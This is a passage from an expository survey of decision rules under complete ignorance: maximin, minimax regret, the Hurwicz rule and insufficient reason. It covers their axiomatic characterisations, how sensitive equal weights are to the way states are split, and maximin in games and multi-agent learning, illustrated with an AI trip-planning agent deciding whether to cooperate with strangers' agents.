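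A rule that lacks admissibility can give an agent very little guidance. Puppe and Schlag describe a firm that must set its price without knowing its rival's, so each possible rival price is a state. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 4, each unit costs 1 to make, and a single customer will pay up to 4 and buys from the cheaper firm. Charging 1 never earns a profit, while charging 2 never makes a loss and earns a profit if the rival charges 2 or more. Yet maximin ranks prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally, because the worst outcome for each is zero profit. Minimax regret picks a price of 3.

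*Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance* (Jaffray and Cohen, 1980) offers another solution, which is to drop the requirement that indifference be transitive. In the table above, an agent could then be indifferent between a and b and between b and c while preferring c to a. The rules the paper characterises depend mainly on an act's best and worst outcomes, and the events that lead to each outcome have only a second-order effect. The drawback is that the agent no longer has a full ranking of its acts.

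### Later characterisations

Arrow and Hurwicz (2011, first published in 1972), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, aimed to characterise complete ignorance. They work with the set of optimal acts instead of a ranking. They require that if some of the optimal acts in a large problem are still available in a smaller one, those acts and no others are optimal there. As Maskin restates their result, combining this condition with symmetry, column duplication and a ban on passing over an act that is nowhere worse than an optimal one leaves only rules that depend on each act's worst payoff m and best payoff M. Any ranking of the pairs (m, M) will do, as long as raising both numbers never lowers an act's rank. The conditions don't include linearity or convexity, so they allow a much larger family of rules than the Hurwicz rule.

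Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, extend the result to agents that have no list of states. Such an agent knows that sharing the work could yield a payoff of 0, 1 or 2, but not which conduct by the counterpart leads to which payoff, so it cannot check whether one act dominates another. Suppose one act could yield 4 or 2 and another 3 or 1. The first act is better in every state if the two higher payoffs occur in the same states, but the agent cannot tell whether they do. Ben Larbi and colleagues combine Arrow and Hurwicz's consistency condition with one new axiom. If every possible outcome of one act is better than every possible outcome of another, adding the same extra outcome to both must not make the first act the worse choice. Under these conditions, too, only an act's best and worst outcomes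 matter.

Lexicographic maximin, the tie-breaking version of the rule, satisfies admissibility. Maskin characterises it for agents that can only rank outcomes. He keeps ordering, row adjunction, symmetry and admissibility, and again requires that states in which all acts give the same outcome make no difference. If there are infinitely many levels of outcome, only lexicographic maximin and its optimistic counterpart, lexicographic maximax, satisfy these axioms. Adding a weak pessimism axiom, that the agent does not always favour the act with the higher best payoff, rules out lexicographic maximax. The proof applies a social choice theorem, treating each state as a person and each act as a policy that affects everyone.

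Gustafsson's result implies that lexicographic maximin must fail column duplication. For example, the rule prefers (1, 5) to (2, 1), because the worst payoffs are equal and the second-worst payoffs are 5 and 2. If the agent splits the first state in two, the acts become (1, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 1). The second-worst payoffs are now 1 and 2, so the preference reverses. Lexicographic maximin also fails continuity.

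In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) asked instead which patterns of behaviour each rule could explain. Their observer knows what an agent does for every set of states the agent might consider possible, but doesn't know the agent's payoffs. If the agent has two actions, maximin can explain its behaviour exactly when the behaviour is "closed under unions". This means that if the agent takes the same action for two sets of possible states, it also takes that action for the set that combines them. In their example, a man who likes only Swiss chocolate eats an unmarked bar when he knows it is Swiss or French, and also when he knows it is Swiss or American. If maximin can explain his behaviour, he must also eat it when all three origins are possible.

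An agent that uses insufficient reason need not behave this way. Suppose eating a Swiss bar is worth 3 more than leaving it, and eating a French or American bar is worth 2 less. If the possible origins are Swiss and one other, the total is 1, so the agent eats the bar. With all three, the total is −1, so the agent leaves it.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that maximin and minimax regret can explain exactly the same behaviour, however many actions the agent has. An agent that minimises its largest regret acts like a maximin agent whose payoffs are the negative regrets, which proves one half of the result. An auditor who only watches an AI agent's choices therefore cannot tell which of the two rules it follows without knowing its payoffs. But the agent in their model always has the same actions. An auditor who can add and remove options might see the ranking of the other options change,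 which would rule out maximin.

### What an axiomatic result can establish

According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), axioms justify a rule in the sense that following the rule is equivalent to accepting them. Anyone who rejects maximin must therefore reject at least one of seven specific requirements, and can look for the one that causes the trouble. According to Suppes, Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak showed in the same volume as Milnor's paper that the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret can give counterintuitive answers in a simple betting game. Such an example counts against a rule but is less informative than the axioms, which help identify what would have to change.

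The theorems cannot establish which axiom to give up. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) finds Arrow and Hurwicz's axioms a convincing reason to reject insufficient reason and minimax regret, and a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. That conclusion follows only for someone more confident in column duplication and row adjunction than in column linearity and admissibility. *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* defends a rule whose choices depend on the whole set of options, arguing that the best act is a compromise and need not win every pairwise comparison. On that view, violating row adjunction is not a defect.

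Counting the axioms each rule satisfies does not help either. Insufficient reason, maximin and minimax regret each satisfy nine of Milnor's ten, and the Hurwicz rule satisfies eight. Adding admissibility would put insufficient reason ahead, and if column duplication were left out, insufficient reason would satisfy all the remaining axioms. Judging each axiom's plausibility separately also settles little, because the contradictions come from combinations of axioms that each look harmless.

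Similar-looking axioms can also support rules that hardly anyone uses. Under special row adjunction, adding an act leaves the ranking of the old acts unchanged if the new act is never better than all of them. Puppe and Schlag replace "better" with "worse" in this condition. The result is "maximin joy", which subtracts each column's lowest payoff from every payoff in that column and then applies maximin. *Maximin Safety* defends the same rule, arguing that it is about as reasonable as minimax regret. In the trip example, maximin joy ranks all four acts equally.

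The theorems also depend on assumptions that are not listed as axioms. Milnor took for granted that any payoff could occur in any state. Puppe and Schlag consider a firm whose payoffs are always lower in a recession than in a boom. A rule that applies maximin to the boom alone then satisfies every axiom in Milnor's characterisation of maximin. Symmetry, the only axiom that compares payoffs across states, does not exclude this rule because no payoff occurs in both states. To single out maximin again, Puppe and Schlag add an axiom and require the ranges of payoffs in the different states to overlap.

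A counterpart's behavior can separate the payoff ranges in much the same way. In the trip example, the agent gets at most 1 if the counterpart obstructs and at least 1 if it joins the plan. If no other payoffs were possible in those two states, the ranges would meet only at 1, which is too little overlap for Puppe and Schlag's theorem to apply. An agent could then accept all the axioms for maximin, and the theorem would not commit it to working alone.

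## Insufficient reason and the division of states

An agent that accepts row adjunction and column linearity, along with the less disputed axioms, must weight all states equally. Both properties are useful for dealing with strangers. Suppose the user in the trip example has insurance that pays 3 if the friend's agent obstructs, whatever the user's own agent does. The payout adds 0.75 to the average of every act, so an agent that uses insufficient reason still shares the work with checks. A maximin agent would lose its clear preference for working alone, because the lowest payoff from sharing is now also 1. Under equal weights, adding new acts doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones either, since each act's average depends only on its own row.

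Equal weights also mean that every payoff affects an option's average. If a better hotel contract raised the fallback's payoff against a passive counterpart from 1 to 2, the fallback's average would rise from 1 to 1.25, the same as sharing's. Its score would not change under any of the other four rules. Insufficient reason therefore satisfies admissibility, while the other rules do not.

### An argument from lotteries

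In *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, Sinn (1980) derives equal weights without assuming column linearity or that payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. He assumes only a transitive ranking and the independence axiom, under which replacing a prize in a lottery with known odds by an equally good one makes the lottery neither better nor worse.

Shifting the payoffs for sharing the work, (2, 2, 0, 1), along one column at a time gives three more rows, (1, 2, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 1, 2). An agent with no idea which state is more likely must rank all four rows equally, because a preference would show that it found some state more plausible than another. If a fair four-sided die picks one of the rows, then by independence, rolling the die is exactly as good as having the original row. Whatever the counterpart does, the die gives 2 with probability 1/2, 1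 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. Sharing the work is therefore worth the same as a gamble with those known odds.

Sinn uses the argument against a common reaction to a choice between two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in an unknown ratio. A player wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of the ball drawn. People usually pay more to bet on the first urn. Howard Raiffa replied that a player can toss a coin to decide which colour to name, which makes the chance of winning exactly 1/2 whatever the second urn contains. Sinn concludes that the second urn was never worth less than the first.

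A maximin agent can agree about the coin and still reject the conclusion. When it had to guess which booking format the friend's agent accepts, it ranked the two formats equally but preferred a coin toss between them to either one. This violates independence, which says that a lottery between two equally good acts is as good as each of them. So the argument will not persuade someone who values known odds for their own sake. It also takes the list of states as given, and it supports equal probabilities only for the states on that list.

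### Splitting a column

Suppose the friend's agent, if it joins the plan, might come from company A or company B. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but a modeller who lists them separately has five columns instead of four.

| Act | Passive | Joins (A) | Joins (B) | Obstructs | Own project | Total | Total before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the work with checks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
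| Work alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Stake everything on the joint plan | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Joint plan with a fallback | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

The agent now commits fully to the joint plan because the weight on joining has risen from 1/4 to 2/5, even though it has learned nothing about the counterpart. Splitting "obstructs" into three states (malice, a software fault and a hijacked account) and leaving the other columns unchanged would instead make the agent work alone, which would total 6 against 5 for sharing.

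Splitting columns can produce any set of positive fractions as weights, so a modeller who is free to divide the states can in effect choose the probabilities. The fallback is the only act that no division can favour. A coin toss between sharing and staking everything is at least as good in every state, so under any division either sharing or staking everything has a higher average than the fallback.

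*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* gives an example in which an investor splits one state in two according to whether there is life on Mars. Learning that there is none removes the duplicate state, and the investor switches to a different investment. In Nehama's example, Alice has to pick a concert without knowing whether Bob will go to hear Bach or Stravinsky. Meeting him is worth 2 to her at the Bach concert and 1 at the Stravinsky. If she gives the two states equal weight, she prefers Bach. If she splits the Stravinsky state by which of two football teams Bob supports and weights all three states equally, she is indifferent. With three teams, she prefers Stravinsky. Nehama considers a decision model ill-defined if irrelevant information like this can change the choice.

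These examples all split only one column. If Alice were just as unsure which football team Bob supports in the case where he likes Bach, every column would split in the same way and the averages would not change. A modeller can therefore avoid some of the problem by applying each distinction to the whole table. For example, Company A or B could just as well have built a passive agent or an obstructive one, and combining the two companies with the four kinds of conduct gives eight columns and the same answer as the original table. But this does not help with distinctions that make sense for only one column, such as whether the conduct comes from malice or a software fault.

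### Counting behaviours, models, operators or copies

When the states are agents, there are several reasonable ways to count them. Suppose a directory lists ten planning agents, and the friend uses one of them. Two companies operate five of the agents, which all run the same model and join the plan. One company operates another three, which each run a different model and obstruct the plan. Of the last two, one is passive and the other pursues its own project, and each has its own model and operator. The user's agent knows all this, but not which of the ten it will meet.

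| One column for each | Columns | Share with checks | Work alone | Stake everything | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 4 | **1.25** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model | 6 | 0.83 | **1** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Operator | 5 | 1.4 | 1 | **1.6** | 1.4 |
| Listed agent | 10 | 1.3 | 1 | **2** | 1.6 |

The same directory supports three different choices. Which count is right depends on how the friend came to use a particular agent. If the friend picked an entry at random, each has a probability of 1/10 and the last row is correct, but then the agent knows the odds and is no longer ignorant. If the friend picked an operator at random and took whatever agent it offered, operators are the right unit to count. If the agent doesn't know how the friend chose, the number of copies in the directory has no clear bearing on which agent it will meet.

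Copies cause a different problem when an agent deals with many of them at once, because counting them as separate unknowns can overstate the chance of success. Suppose an agent can send the same request to ten strangers' agents and gets 3 if at least one complies, or 0 if none does. Doing the job without them is worth 2. If each of the ten may comply or refuse, there are 1,024 combinations, and all ten refuse in only one. If the agent gives each combination equal weight, asking is worth almost 3. But if all ten run the same model and respond alike to the same request, only two states are possible, and asking is worth 1.5, so the agent should do the job itself. Real copies can have different instructions or vary by chance, so the value of asking may lie between these two figures.

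When states fall into groups, Sinn has the agent draw a tree, give the branches at each fork equal weight, and multiply the weights along each path. His example is a mistake by the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert about the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses. D'Alembert reasoned that a head on the first toss makes the second unnecessary, so he counted three equally likely cases (heads, tails then heads, and tails then tails) and got 2/3. In the tree, the first case has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, so the correct answer is 3/4.

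In the directory, a tree that forks first by model, then by operator and copy, gives each model a probability of 1/6, however many copies there are. A company therefore can't increase its model's probability by listing it fifty more times. But the modeller still has to choose the first fork, and the agent will work alone if that fork is by model but share if it is by behaviour.

Savage illustrated this difficulty with an urn containing two balls, which may be both white, both black or one of each. Treating these three possibilities as equally likely gives the mixed pair a probability of 1/3. Treating each order in which the balls can be drawn as a separate case gives four equally likely cases, two of them mixed, and a probability of 1/2. Sinn proposes that someone with no reason to prefer either division give both equal weight, which makes the probability 5/12.

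For the trip, this means averaging the results from the four-column and five-column tables. Sharing then scores 1.325 and staking everything scores 1.3, so sharing narrowly wins. But adding a third division, in which three companies might have built the agent that joins, changes the scores to 1.38 for sharing and 1.53 for staking everything, so staking everything wins. The choice now depends on how many divisions the modeller lists, just as it previously depended on how the modeller divided the states.

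### Weights that near-copies share

Agents are rarely exact duplicates. Two products may run slightly different versions of a model, and a tree has to treat them as either the same or different. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes weights that vary with similarity. The method was developed for benchmarks, where many similar tasks can distort an overall score, but it applies to any list with a measure of distance between its items.

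The construction works like a local vote. Each point within a chosen radius of at least one item has one vote, which is split equally among the items within that radius. Suppose three items lie on a line, with the third far from the other two. If the first two are identical, they get 1/2 of the total weight between them, as a single item would. As they move apart, their joint weight rises to 3/5 at a distance of one radius and 2/3 at two radii. From that distance on, all three items have equal weights.

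Berriaud and Wattenhofer also found that their axioms conflict. One might want a tight cluster to have the same total weight as a single item at that spot, symmetrical items to have equal weights, and items that are very close together to have nearly equal weights. Their counterexample has one lone item and a cluster of three. If the three form an equilateral triangle, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count almost as one item, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4, however small the whole cluster is. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore settle for a weaker condition, under which adding a near-copy hardly changes the weights of items far from it.

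Their method deals with redundancy, but the user has to supply a measure of distance and so decide what makes two agents alike. The distances between the three obstructive agents in the directory would be close to zero if based on behaviour, but might be large if based on code.

### Binmore's objection and Gustafsson's theorem

The economist Ken Binmore considers sensitivity to splitting a fatal flaw in insufficient reason. According to Gustafsson, Binmore argues that someone who knows nothing about the states has no reason to accept that two duplicates are different states with equal probabilities. Binmore considers column duplication an indispensable axiom for decisions under ignorance, along with row adjunction, symmetry, ordering and strong domination.

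Gustafsson replies that the objection would rule out every decision rule, because none can satisfy Binmore's list of axioms once admissibility replaces strong domination. In his proof, the other axioms rank act a, with payoffs (2, 1, 1), equal to act c, with payoffs (2, 2, 1), but admissibility ranks c higher. The proof needs only a weak form of symmetry, which applies when just two acts are available and swapping the payoffs in two states turns one act into the other.

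Every rule must therefore violate at least one of column duplication, admissibility, row adjunction, symmetry and transitivity. The protective criterion, a refinement of maximin, violates transitivity. Richard Pettigrew's generalised Hurwicz rule weights each payoff by its rank in the row. If all the weights are positive, the rule satisfies admissibility, so it must also be sensitive to how states are split.

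Binmore's position is still consistent, because his list of conditions includes strong domination but not admissibility, and maximin and the Hurwicz rule satisfy everything on it. So the disagreement is about admissibility. Gustafsson argues for it on the ground that c has an advantage over a and no disadvantage. Suppose two bookings are identical except that one also gives a refund if the friend's agent turns out to be passive. An agent that saw no reason to prefer the refundable one would be hard to defend to its user.

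Nehama accepts this kind of drawback. His rule is maximin with ties broken by the best payoff, so splitting a state doesn't change how acts are ranked. But the rule ranks a and c equally, because they have the same worst and best payoffs. If working alone were impossible in the trip example, the rule would rank staking everything first, because three acts would tie with a worst payoff of 0 and staking everything has the highest best payoff of the three.

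The theorem shows that any rule satisfying the other four conditions is sensitive to splitting, but not that all such rules are equally sensitive. Lexicographic maximin is sensitive only where worst payoffs tie. Duplicating columns can't change a row's worst payoff, so no amount of splitting would stop this rule from recommending working alone in the trip example. Under insufficient reason, splitting can reverse the ranking of any two acts unless one is at least as good as the other in every state. Gustafsson has refuted the claim that sensitivity alone disqualifies a rule, but insufficient reason is still unusually sensitive.

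### Dividing states by their outcomes

The arbitrariness would disappear if there were one correct way to divide the states. Gustafsson considers a principle that treats two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. Two outcomes count as the same when rationality requires indifference between them.

The word "possible" is important. If the principle considered only the acts available to the agent, companies A and B would be in the same column in the trip example, and the agent would share the work. Suppose we then added an act that yields 1 if company A's agent joins and 0 otherwise. No sensible agent would choose this act, but it would put the two companies in separate columns, and the agent would switch to staking everything. Adding a useless act would therefore change the ranking of the others, which violates row adjunction.

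Considering all possible acts avoids this but produces a huge number of states. Someone could offer a bet on almost any difference between two counterparts, and the bet would have different outcomes in the two cases. Differences in company, server location and version number would therefore all divide the states, and the agent would have no practical way to list them. Gustafsson acknowledges that the number of states would probably become enormous, and leaves the problem of how to divide them unsolved.

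He also considers weighting each act's distinct outcomes equally, without using states. Splitting a state would then make no difference. In the trip example, staking everything would score 2, because its only outcomes are 0 and 4, and it would beat every other act. But an act's score would no longer depend on how many states lead to each outcome. Acts a and c from Gustafsson's proof can both yield only 1 or 2, so they tie, and admissibility fails again.

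Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, divide partners in a more practical way, grouping them together if the same policy is the best response to all of them. The "minimum coverage set" is a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner and would no longer do so if any policy were removed. A training pool then needs one partner from each group.

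In the trip example, the set consists of sharing, working alone and staking everything. A counterpart with its own project doesn't need a separate group, because sharing and working alone are both best responses to it. The pool therefore has three partners, but the averages depend on which partner represents the group for which sharing is best. If the passive counterpart represents it, sharing, staking everything and the fallback all average 1.33. If the counterpart with its own project does, staking everything averages 1.33 and the other acts average 1. Adding a policy to those available to the agent can also change the groups. Rahman and colleagues want an agent that can recognise its partner and adapt, and for that purpose covering all the groups matters more than their exact weights.

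### Training against a uniform mix of partners

A designer who trains an agent against a pool of partners, each drawn equally often, applies insufficient reason to the pool's members. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write this standard objective as the agent's expected return averaged over K partner policies, each with weight 1/K. Villin and colleagues' warning that a policy is optimal only for the distribution used in training applies to this uniform distribution too. Equal weighting is not neutral, because whoever built the pool decided what counted as one partner.

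Pools can contain unintended duplicates. Teiletche and colleagues point out that the usual measures of diversity compare partners' movements, so two cooks who take different paths through a kitchen count as different even if both only carry onions. In their tests, pools built by other methods consisted mostly of partners that fetched onions, and agents trained on those pools rarely learned to fetch onions themselves. Teiletche and colleagues instead use a language model to describe distinct styles of play and turn each description into a program. This divides partners by behaviour, and the language model's descriptions determine which behaviours count as different.

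Removing duplicates does not give every partner equal influence on the result. In the trip example, the payoffs of the four acts differ by up to 3 if the counterpart joins, but only by 1 if it obstructs, so the first column affects the ranking more. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) describes a similar effect in training, where an agent that maximises its average can do well with easy partners and neglect difficult ones. The remedy is to draw difficult partners more often, which Teiletche and colleagues also do. In the extreme case, the agent always trains with the partner it does worst with, so the objective becomes maximin over the pool and duplicates make no difference.

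The weights matter less if the trained agent can tell its partners apart. If it recognised each partner before committing to an action, it could always give its best response, and this policy would be best under any positive weights. Equal weights affect the outcome when the agent must act before it can recognise its partner, as in the trip example, where it discovers too late that the counterpart has wandered off. They do not help with conduct that is missing from the pool.

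A designer should therefore decide what counts as one partner before building the pool, preferably from evidence about how the agent will meet others after deployment. Without such evidence, the designer can repeat the calculation with the partners grouped by behaviour, by model, by operator and by copy. In the trip example, if the other three columns keep equal weights, sharing the work remains the best act as long as "joins the plan" has a weight below 1/3. That weight is 1/4 when the directory is grouped by behaviour, which makes sharing the best act, but 2/5 when it is grouped by operator, which does not. Equal weights alone therefore do not justify either choice.

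## Maximin as a guarantee against hostile agents

Maximin needs no weights. An agent that follows it gets at least the security level of its chosen act, whatever the counterpart does. In the trip example, working alone yields 1 whether the friend's agent joins the plan, obstructs it or ignores it.

The guarantee holds even if the state depends on the act, a dependence that Savage's condition rules out. No reaction by the counterpart can push an act's payoff below the lowest number in the act's row. If the friend's agent could read the other agent's plans, working alone would still yield 1. For a mixed act, the guarantee requires that the counterpart not see the random outcome before it responds. The coin toss between two booking formats guarantees an average of 2 against a hostile counterpart that knows the coin is fair, but not against one that sees how the coin lands before deciding which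 format to accept.

McCracken and Bowling (2004) point out in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that an agent can calculate its maximin strategy before it meets anyone, so it avoids playing poorly at first while it learns about its opponent. But the agent may settle for much less than the opponent would have let it have. If the friend's agent was willing to join, working alone gives up 3 units. Two maximin agents can also each pass up a joint plan that both would have preferred, as in the stag hunt game.

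### Zero-sum games and other games

Game theorists also recommend maximin for two-player zero-sum games, where one side wins whatever the other loses. Their central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two players are in equilibrium and the agent's expected payoff is v. The opponent cannot gain by changing its strategy, so in a zero-sum game it cannot push the agent's payoff below v, and the agent's strategy has a security level of v. The agent cannot gain by changing its strategy either, so none of its strategies gets more than v against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and none has a higher security level. An equilibrium strategy is therefore a maximin strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies the converse, that every maximin strategy is an equilibrium strategy.

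In rock-paper-scissors, for example, let R, P and S be the probabilities with which the agent plays each move. Its expected payoff is P − S against rock, S − R against paper and R − P against scissors. These three numbers sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and the best possible security level is 0. The agent reaches it only by playing each move with probability 1/3.

The argument fails when the players' interests are not directly opposed, because an opponent that cannot gain by changing its strategy may still be able to hurt the agent by doing so. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. Under maximin, a driver always swerves, which guarantees at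 least −1. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and gets −0.1 on average, but a driver who follows that strategy against someone who never swerves gets −1.9 on average.

Maximin can guarantee a payoff as high as the expected payoff in equilibrium. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender chooses which of three targets to protect and an attacker chooses which to attack. In equilibrium, the defender protects the targets with probabilities of about 0.31, 0.47 and 0.22 and has an expected payoff of −0.96, but this can fall to −3.06 if the attacker departs from equilibrium. The maximin strategy uses probabilities of about 0.61, 0.01 and 0.37 and guarantees −0.96 whatever the attacker does. The equilibrium strategy is better only if the attacker makes mistakes that happen to favour it.

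### Between a hostile and a rational opponent

Ganzfried's "safe equilibrium" is a compromise between assuming that the opponent is hostile and assuming that it is rational, for cases where neither assumption seems right. In its simplest form, the agent supposes that the opponent minimises the agent's payoff with probability ε, and otherwise does what is best for itself given the agent's strategy. The agent chooses its best reply to this mixture. Ganzfried proves that such an equilibrium exists for every value of ε.

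In Chicken, the hostile opponent always drives straight. Swerving is better whenever the chance of meeting a driver who goes straight exceeds 10%, so once ε is above 0.1 the agent always swerves, as maximin recommends. Below that value, swerving with probability 0.9 is still a safe equilibrium strategy, because the rational opponent can go straight just often enough to bring the total chance to 10%.

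The security game also has a middle range. The equilibrium strategy is a safe equilibrium strategy for ε up to 0.314, and the maximin strategy is one from 0.569. Between these values, Ganzfried finds a third strategy, with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. Its worst expected payoff is −1.77, between those of the other two.

An opponent may depart from equilibrium without being malicious or foolish. Ganzfried notes that it may value the outcomes differently than the agent supposes, or may have calculated a different equilibrium. He suggests a larger ε where mistakes could kill people, as in driving or national security. Like the optimism weight α in the Hurwicz rule, ε is a number that someone has to choose. Both rules give some weight to the worst case, but the Hurwicz rule gives the rest to the agent's best payoff, while safe equilibrium gives it to an opponent pursuing its own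 interests. The agent must therefore know those interests, which is difficult when the opponent is unfamiliar.

Safe equilibria can also be hard to compute. A linear program finds a maximin strategy efficiently in a two-player table, but Ganzfried proves that finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known. His exact algorithm took less than a second on average for two players with 20 strategies each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five each. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes another family of equilibria between the same two extremes, in which players choose how much protection they want against one another's deviations.

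### Learning to play for the worst case

Maximin entered multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, in 1994, when Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced an algorithm called minimax-Q. The older Q-learning algorithm estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each position of a game. Minimax-Q keeps a separate estimate, Q(x, a, o), for each position x, each action a of the agent and each action o of the opponent. After a move that brings a reward r and leads to a new position x′, the agent updates its estimate:

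Q(x, a, o) ← (1 − η) × Q(x, a, o) + η × [r + γ × V(x′)]

Here η is the learning rate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. To find V(x′), the agent treats its estimates for the new position as a payoff table, with its own actions as rows and the opponent's as columns. V(x′) is the highest security level of any mixed act in that table. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every combination of actions and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

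Littman tested minimax-Q on a soccer game played on a grid of 20 squares. A clever defender can block a predictable attacker forever, so a good policy has to choose some moves at random. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, each for a million steps. All four won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. He then held each policy fixed and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, while the Q-learning policies won none.

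In theory, a minimax-Q policy should break even against any challenger, and Littman attributes the shortfall to incomplete training. Tests against only a few opponents can also mislead. One Q-learning policy won 76.3% of its games against Littman's hand-programmed opponent, more than either minimax-Q policy, because it had happened to learn a perfect defence against that opponent.

A trained policy can therefore fall short of the guarantee that its estimates imply. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) notes that a strategy calculated from learned values may not be the game's actual maximin strategy. *Zero-sum turn games using QQ-learning* (2025) finds the same problem in complex games, where training has to stop before the agent has explored every position. A developer who relies on the guarantee should test the policy against opponents trained to beat it, as Littman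 did.

Minimax-Q does not take advantage of weak opponents, and Littman acknowledges that zero-sum games leave out cooperation. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) extended the approach to games in which the other agent may be on the same side. The learning agent calculates its values as in minimax-Q when it faces a "foe", and when it faces a "friend" it assumes that both will choose the combination of actions that is best for the learning agent. But it has to know in advance which of the two it faces, as *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. It does not know this when it meets a stranger, and if it labels every stranger a foe, it uses maximin with all of them.

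McCracken and Bowling let the agent risk a limited amount on its beliefs about the opponent. The agent acts on its model of the opponent, but uses only strategies whose expected payoff cannot fall below the maximin value by more than a set allowance. After each round, the allowance grows by what the agent gained above the maximin value or shrinks by what it lost below it. The allowance also receives a small supplement that declines over time, but the agent mostly risks its earlier gains. McCracken and Bowling prove that in the long run the agent's average payoff is at least the maximin value, even against the worst opponent.

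The method was tested on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, all of which tried to predict their opponents. With the method added, 15 of the programs scored significantly better, and none scored significantly worse. A 25th competitor, which played the maximin strategy of choosing at random, had come 20th in the original ranking. The method depends on many rounds with similar stakes, so it offers little protection against a single catastrophic loss.

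### A payment that arrives whatever the agent does

Maximin violates column linearity, the axiom that adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state should not change the ranking. Suppose an agent can delegate a task to a counterpart or do it alone. If a platform pays 2 to any agent whose counterpart refuses to help, whichever act the agent chose, the payment can change how maximin ranks the two acts.

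| Act | Counterpart refuses | Counterpart helps | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Do it alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate, with compensation | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Do it alone, with compensation | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A maximin agent does the task alone without the compensation but delegates with it. Yet in both cases, doing the task alone is better by 1 if the counterpart refuses, and delegating is better by 2 if it helps. The compensation is not evidence about whether the counterpart will help. It changes the choice only because an agent that works alone now does better when the counterpart refuses, so the worst case for working alone is now that the counterpart helps.

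Payoffs on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale already reflect the fact that people with something to fall back on can reasonably take more risk, so this fact does not justify the switch. If the same sum of money is worth more to someone who would otherwise have nothing, it does not add the same utility to both acts, and column linearity does not apply.

A better defence is that the agent may have to promise a result. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) describes contracts in which an agent commits to achieving some number of a client's goals and is paid according to how many it can guarantee. Suppose the payoffs in the table count goals achieved. The agent can promise one goal if it works alone and none if it delegates. If someone else completes two further goals whenever the counterpart refuses, the agent can promise two by delegating but still one by working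 alone. It then makes sense to switch to delegating, because the agent's payment depends on how many goals it can promise.

An agent that simply wants to do well for its user has no such reason, and for it the violation is a weakness that others can exploit. A platform could get maximin agents to delegate more by offering compensation that doesn't make delegation any better relative to working alone. If the platform then failed to pay, an agent that had delegated could end up with 0, less than it could have guaranteed without the offer.

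### Small gains in the worst state

Maximin also fails admissibility, so it can rank two acts equally even when one is never worse than the other and sometimes better. Lexicographic maximin avoids this by breaking ties, but it violates column duplication and continuity.

A more serious objection concerns acts that do not tie. Puppe and Schlag compare an act that pays 0 in one state and 20 in the other with an act that pays 1 and 10. Maximin chooses the second, giving up 10 units in one state to gain 1 in the other. It would still choose the second if the first act paid 2,000 instead of 20 and the second paid 0.01 instead of 1.

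The usual reply, that some losses are so bad that avoiding them should come first, is a good reason for caution but not for maximin specifically. An agent that handles a user's rent money should not risk it for a chance of a large profit, but the payoff table should already show such a catastrophic loss as a very low number. With −1,000 in place of the 0, equal weights would also favour the safe act, which would average 5.5 against −490 for the risky one. An agent needs maximin only if it distrusts every set of weights, including those that make the catastrophe fairly likely.

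Maximin also ranks acts by their worst cases when both fall on the same side of the threshold for catastrophe. Suppose anything below 5 is a catastrophe. Maximin prefers an act with a security level of 1 to one with a security level of 0, although it is no safer. It also prefers a security level of 6.1 to one of 6, although both are safe, no matter how much better the second act's other outcomes are.

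A rule that fits the reply better excludes every act whose security level is below the threshold and chooses among the rest in some other way. Tennenholtz's designer similarly requires a guarantee of at least a given payoff, not the highest possible guarantee. In the trip example, a threshold of 1 leaves only working alone. With a threshold of 0, all four acts are acceptable, and an agent that then uses equal weights shares the work with checks. Someone still has to set the threshold, and the rule needs a fallback for when no act meets it.

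### States in which every act does badly

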